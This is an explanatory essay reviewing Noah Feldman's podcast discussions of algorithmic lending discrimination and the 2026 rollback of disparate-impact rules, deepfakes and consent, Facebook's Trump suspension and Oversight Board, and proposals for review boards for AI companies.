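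Some scholars would improve the scrutiny of inputs rather than reduce it. Bartlett, Morse, Wallace and a colleague (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose a statistical test for the inputs to any algorithmic decision, derived from employment-discrimination cases. Their approach has the advantage of fitting the law as courts already apply it. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that someone bringing a disparate-impact claim must identify the policy that caused the disparity, which is difficult to do from outcomes alone. Gillis would reply by pointing to the Boston simulation, in which the differences remained after the ten most suspect variables were removed. A test that takes inputs one at a time can miss what they reveal in combination. She accepts that her own remedy needs a change in legal thinking, and mentions this first when Feldman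 asks how far out on the edge she is.

### Credit law in late 2026

Feldman closes the discussion by warning that the law was moving in the opposite direction. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had just proposed making it harder to sue lenders, landlords and insurers over algorithms with discriminatory results. Gillis reports that the department dropped the sections on algorithms from its final rule in September 2020. Feldman was still right about the direction, although a different agency took the decisive step.

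The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the act, included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from 1977. In April 2025 a White House order told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB proposed deleting the effects test that November. It received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau argues that the credit act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never allowed claims based on effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*.

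According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and had told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A pricing algorithm with no race variable will seldom provide such evidence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes. A lender can still run Gillis's test on itself, but the federal agencies best placed to require the test have moved away from disparate impact, the idea it is based on.

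Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and the new rule leaves state laws unchanged, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explained in May. The rule will have the greatest effect on credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some business lending. Lenders in these markets largely have no duty to record race, so a regulator's own test population would have been most useful there.

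Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington in May 2026. Two of the four plaintiffs are private companies, the statistical consultancy BLDS and the software developer SolasAI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the bureau because the credit act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) announced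 it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as its first draft did in 2021, except for those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must check their training data for biases that could cause discrimination, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Under strict conditions they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, which is close to Gillis's idea of using race to test a lending algorithm but not to set loan prices. The Act sets no numerical limit on the gap a lender may leave between groups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them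 until as late as December 2027.

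## Danielle Citron on deepfakes, and the Facebook episodes on company self-regulation

Danielle Citron came on the show eleven weeks after Turner Lee and Gillis, who were worried about algorithms that misjudge people. Her worry was deepfakes, which show people doing things they never did. She was vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, and had testified about deepfakes to the House Intelligence Committee that June. In Pushkin Industries' *Truth in the Time of Deepfakes* (2019), she says a careful viewer can still sometimes spot the flaws, but she expects rapid progress over the next six to nine months, and soon fakes that may be impossible to detect.

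### Consent and deception

Feldman first asks whether the government could ban deepfakes, as it bans him from keeping a surface-to-air missile in his backyard. Citron replies that the missile has only one use, while deepfakes have several good ones. She cites a man with the paralysing disease ALS who can no longer speak and who pioneered the use of synthetic audio to voice his thoughts. She also describes another paralysed man who agreed with his wife to have a sex video made from photographs of him. Citron thinks a ban is neither possible nor desirable, and wants the law to intervene when the person shown did not consent.

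That line is hard to draw, because writers have always used real people in their work without asking. Feldman's example is Curtis Sittenfeld's novel based on the life of Laura Bush, which could have included sex scenes and still counted as protected speech. Citron answers that readers know a novel is fiction, whereas the maker of a deepfake passes it off as real. Feldman objects that if the deception is what makes a deepfake wrong, a caption saying "it's not Feldman" would make a fake sex video of him acceptable, and he doesn't think the caption would make him feel much better. Citron concedes that a label is only a "half measure". It may protect his reputation, but someone has still decided for him how others will see him sexually. People who find the video by searching for his name may also never see the label.

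Citron's main example is Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose enemies circulated a fake sex video of her. Ayyub knew it was fake, but she vomited when she saw it and could barely eat or sleep for weeks. Strangers filled her inbox with sexual demands, and some people urged others to rape her. Citron tells the story to answer Feldman's objection that nobody mistakes a Jason Bourne film for reality. It shows that viewers can be fooled when a video lacks the signals that mark a film as fiction. But the video hurt Ayyub even though she knew it was fake, so a more sceptical public would have spared her only part of the harm.

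### When people stop believing video

Feldman thinks deepfakes may fool people only temporarily. In the late nineteenth century many people believed photographs of fairies and spirits, and Soviet officials later removed purged colleagues from group portraits one at a time. People eventually learned that photographs can be faked, and he suggests they might learn the same about video within a couple of years.

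Citron warns that people who trust no recording may believe whatever suits them, and that wrongdoers may dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. She and Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, call the wrongdoers' advantage the "liar's dividend". Her example is Donald Trump, who admitted taking part in the conversation on the *Access Hollywood* tape and later suggested that the voice might not be his. In their 2019 article *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron add that the dividend grows as the public learns about the technology, because a false denial works best on people who know how convincing a fake can be.

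In his closing remarks, Feldman nevertheless predicts that the need for regulation may fall as scepticism rises. He makes an exception for sexual privacy, which he calls a separate and serious concern. He doesn't address the liar's dividend, which would increase with greater scepticism.

The two also discuss how to expose a fake. When someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her sound drunk, journalists could disprove it by playing the original, but most people have no original to play. Feldman half-seriously wonders whether he should let his phone record everything he says. Citron expects companies to require constant recording, starting with their chief executives, so that a well-timed fake can't wreck a share offering. She fears that ordinary people would then face the same pressure, as they have from insurers to wear fitness trackers. When companies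 ask her about such recording services, she advises against them.

Citron is usually optimistic about technical fixes, but she reports that technologists doubt there will ever be a perfect deepfake detector. The remaining defenses are users who think before they share and journalists who know how to check for fakes. She mentions that the *Wall Street Journal* has begun training its staff. These defenses could slow a political hoax, but they would have done little for Ayyub, whose video spread from phone to phone.

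### What the law asks of platforms

Feldman and Citron never discuss her most far-reaching proposal on air. Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, protects a site that ignores abuse as well as one that works hard to prevent it. In their article, Chesney and Citron propose that a platform keep this protection only if it takes reasonable steps to deal with unlawful uses of its service. Someone suing over a fake sex video would still have to prove that the video was unlawful, but a platform with no proper system for handling complaints could no longer get the case dismissed under Section 230.

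The free-speech objection is that "reasonable" is vague. A platform that fears lawsuits will delete satire and true accusations along with the fakes, because keeping an unlawful post could hurt it far more than removing a lawful one. Citron replies that a court would look at the platform's general practices, not at whether it missed one video, and that judges apply standards of reasonable care in many other fields. She also argues that the present immunity itself suppresses speech, since abuse drives its victims offline. This is a good answer for a large company with a compliance department. It is less convincing for a small one, which benefits from Section 230 mainly because it ends a case early, before anyone has to pay to establish what was reasonable.

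Congress took a narrower approach with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to take down such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties.

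The Act follows Citron in making consent the central question, but it gives victims no new right to sue a platform. Its 48-hour deadline also encourages platforms to remove too much, as critics feared her own proposal would, because checking a request takes longer than granting it. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative supported a criminal ban but warned that people could misuse the removal system.

Political fakes fall outside the Act unless they are sexual. In October 2020 the feed carried an episode of Eric Lander's *Brave New Planet* about whether deepfakes could, in the words of Pushkin Industries, "provoke international conflicts or swing elections". In January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, fake images of him in custody circulated online. Science Friday reported on them in a programme that also covered users' requests to Grok, X's chatbot,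 for sexualised pictures of real women. The Act offers a remedy for some of the pictures of women, but not for the fake images of Maduro.

### Facebook's rules and Feldman's stake

So the platforms decide whether to remove most false videos. In 2019 Facebook left the slowed-down Pelosi video up but reduced its reach. In January 2020 Monika Bickert, its vice president of content policy, announced a rule on manipulated media. Facebook would remove a video if artificial intelligence had altered it and it would probably mislead an ordinary viewer into thinking someone had said words they never said. Parody was exempt. The rule would not have applied to the Pelosi video, which was made without AI and used her own words.

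Feldman interviewed Bickert thirteen months later, but neither mentioned deepfakes. They discussed Facebook's suspension of Trump after the attack on the Capitol, a decision the company had just referred to its Oversight Board. At the start of Pushkin Industries' *Inside Facebook’s Decision to Ban Trump* (2021), Feldman calls himself "the very opposite of a disinterested observer". He had helped come up with the Board, worked as a paid consultant to Facebook during the three years it took to set the Board up, and still advised the company on free expression. He and Bickert were friends and had taught a class together. In *Noah Feldman on Hyper-Productivity, Learning 10+ Languages, DAOs*, Ferriss says Facebook was also a client of Feldman's consulting firm, Ethical Compass.

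GovAI, then an Oxford research centre on AI governance, held a webinar on the Board's design shortly before the Board began work. In it, Feldman recalls having the idea in 2017, on a bike ride in the hills behind Palo Alto. He had just published a biography of James Madison and was staying with Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer. Many democracies let a constitutional court decide what speech the state may restrict, and he thought a company could set up something similar. Mark Zuckerberg had been looking for years for a way to give up some of his power over speech on Facebook. An earlier experiment in letting users vote on changes had failed because too few took part, and a court would let him hand over decisions without holding elections.

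### Suspending a president

Bickert tells Feldman that her staff flagged a video and a written post by Trump while the attack was under way. In the video he told his supporters he loved them. The company read this as praise for the rioters, which broke its rule against celebrating violence. It removed both posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. According to Just Security's *The Facebook Oversight Board’s Trump Ban Decision Is About More Than Trump*, Facebook made the suspension indefinite the next day and referred the matter to the Board on 21 January.

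Feldman's questions are better than his friendship with Bickert might suggest. He points out that Facebook acted on what Trump wrote after the violence began, not on his speech to the crowd beforehand, and that Trump's lawyers could use this in the impeachment trial then taking place. He asks whether any specific rule allowed an indefinite suspension. Bickert explains that the 24-hour ban was routine but that the company extended it because of "circumstances on the ground", so there was no such rule. He also asks why Facebook turned against Trump only once Congress had confirmed his defeat and he was less of a threat to the company. Bickert repeats that Trump had not previously reached the threshold for a ban. This doesn't explain why Facebook went beyond its rules when it did, but Feldman moves on.

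The Facebook episodes contain little about automated moderation. Bickert lists three ways her team finds posts to review: reports from users, technology that looks for likely violations, and outside partners such as election officials. She gives no error rates for the technology, and Feldman doesn't ask for any. The volume of COVID-19 posts shows why a company relies on it. Bickert says Facebook removed some 12 million between March and about October 2020 and put warning labels on more than 160 million.

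Feldman asks about the algorithm that matters most to users, which chooses what appears in their news feed. Critics say that it drives people apart by showing them what like-minded friends share, and that removing the worst posts is a "band aid". He asks whether Bickert's team should have a say in the feed as well. She answers that Facebook directs people to reliable information, that news makes up perhaps less than five per cent of what is on the site, and that American polarisation has been growing for decades. All of that may be true, but she doesn't answer his question about the ranking.

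On 5 May 2021, the Board upheld the original suspension but condemned Facebook for making it indefinite, which it called an "indeterminate and standardless penalty", and gave the company six months to review it. Feldman released a solo episode the next day, *Understanding the Facebook Oversight Board Decision*. Pushkin Industries describes it in a single line, but Feldman gave his opinion at length that week in Harvard Law Today's *Did Facebook’s Oversight Board get the Trump decision right*. He was proud of the Board. He thought commentators who accused it of dodging the decision had failed to recognise a "remand", in which a higher court tells a lower body to redo its work properly. His one reservation was that the six-month period looked to him more like a compromise than a principle.

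Columbia Journalism Review's *Did the Facebook Oversight Board drop the ball on Trump* quotes a similar defence from Kate Klonick, a law professor who had studied the Board from the inside. She said its members were not willing "to simply carry water" for Facebook on hard decisions. But their refusal also left the decision about Trump to Facebook, which suspended him for two years. Evelyn Douek, another scholar of online speech, said on a podcast that few of the company's responses to the Board's recommendations went beyond "the bare minimum", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2021). Stanford Law School's *Meta Reinstates Trump’s Accounts* records that in January 2023 the company, by then called Meta, announced that the risk had "sufficiently receded" and that Trump could return.

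### Who sets the Board's limits

Jamal Greene, one of the Board's co-chairs, says in Pushkin Industries' *Inside The Facebook Oversight Board* (2022) that it has received 500,000 appeals and decided 17 cases, while users post about a billion items a day. The Board therefore picks cases that could affect many others. Its effect depends on whether Facebook's engineers can apply a ruling across the site, where "both machines and humans" enforce the rules. Greene and his colleagues are not engineers, so when the company says a change is too expensive or complicated, they find it hard to know whether to believe it. He says the Board is hiring technical staff for this reason.

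The Board also depends on Facebook for facts. During the Trump case, it asked about "cross-check", a system that gave certain users' posts extra review before removal. Facebook replied that the system covered a small number of people. The Board later learned from a whistleblower's leaked documents, not through its own powers, that it covered millions. Facebook defended its answer by saying that this was small relative to its total number of users. Greene calls the answer lawyerly and says Facebook has promised to give fuller ones.

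In the GovAI webinar, Feldman defends the Board by appealing to Facebook's self-interest. He argues that nobody gives up power except to gain something, and that a company under this much scrutiny can win trust only by really giving some up. Board members serve renewable three-year terms and are paid by a trust that Facebook funded but doesn't control. They publish their reasons, which outsiders can criticise. Klonick also saw "great potential" in the Board to give users a right to fair procedure, which they had largely lacked.

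The same reasoning implies a limit to company self-regulation. Allan Dafoe, who chaired the webinar, suggested that speech was the easy case, since decisions about posts cost Facebook little profit compared with decisions about advertising or how addictive the product is. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a researcher on AI policy, pointed out that the Board would probably have no say over which posts the algorithms promote, and worried that it would distract regulators from such matters. Feldman answered that constitutional courts start small and expand, and that the Board could already tell Facebook that its rules did not fit its values and that it must write new ones.

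Bickert's account contradicts him on this last point. She says Facebook will obey the Board's ruling on a particular post and will look for identical posts shared in the same way, but that guidance on policy "is not binding on us". Facebook promised only to reply to such guidance within thirty days, and it keeps the power to write the rules.

The Board's advice can still change Meta's policies. In 2023 the Board took up a video of Joe Biden edited, without AI, to make him appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. In February 2024 it agreed that the 2020 rule on manipulated media allowed the video but called the rule incoherent, since it covered only AI and only invented speech. That April Meta announced that it would label a wider range of altered material and stop removing videos merely for being manipulated. Meta was not obliged to make these changes, though adding labels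 required little sacrifice. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a critical article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the Board has avoided the hardest questions and offers no meaningful measure of its impact. Greene's answer to Feldman on measurement supports this criticism, since he would judge the Board by who engages with it and trusts it, which measures its reputation more than any change in what Facebook does.

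Feldman ends the Greene interview largely agreeing with the critics. He says the Board can guide Facebook case by case but lacks the capacity to "fundamentally transform the way the company does business". Judging by these episodes, the Board has made Facebook explain itself better and has corrected some mistakes, but the company still decides what the Board may review.

### Review boards for AI companies

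Feldman had already begun to apply the idea to AI. In the GovAI webinar he proposed borrowing from the institutional review boards that approve or block research on human subjects at universities and hospitals. An AI company would publicly commit to submitting certain decisions, such as whether to deploy a system, to an outside board with technical and ethical expertise. The board would need the power to refuse, or its approval would be worth nothing. He was "toying with" setting up a board that companies could rent. He cited Google's advisory council on AI as a warning, since it collapsed almost as soon as it was formed in 2019.

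He illustrated the plan with a lender whose algorithm is a trade secret. The board would inspect it in confidence, run the kind of outcome tests Gillis recommends, and tell the public what it had tested and probably what it had found. This would get around the secrecy that hampered ProPublica's study of COMPAS. But a company that hires its reviewer chooses both the reviewer and the questions, so the plan would share the Oversight Board's weakness unless a law required the review.

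Since ChatGPT appeared, Feldman has called for law as well. His Bloomberg column of 3 April 2023 was titled "Regulating AI will be essential. And complicated", and that spring he discussed the urgency of regulating such tools on a podcast with the former prosecutor Preet Bharara, according to its producer, CAFE. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, the January 2026 paper he co-wrote, focuses more on AI systems than on the companies that build them. It proposes designing AI to follow legal rules and to borrow the methods judges use to interpret them.
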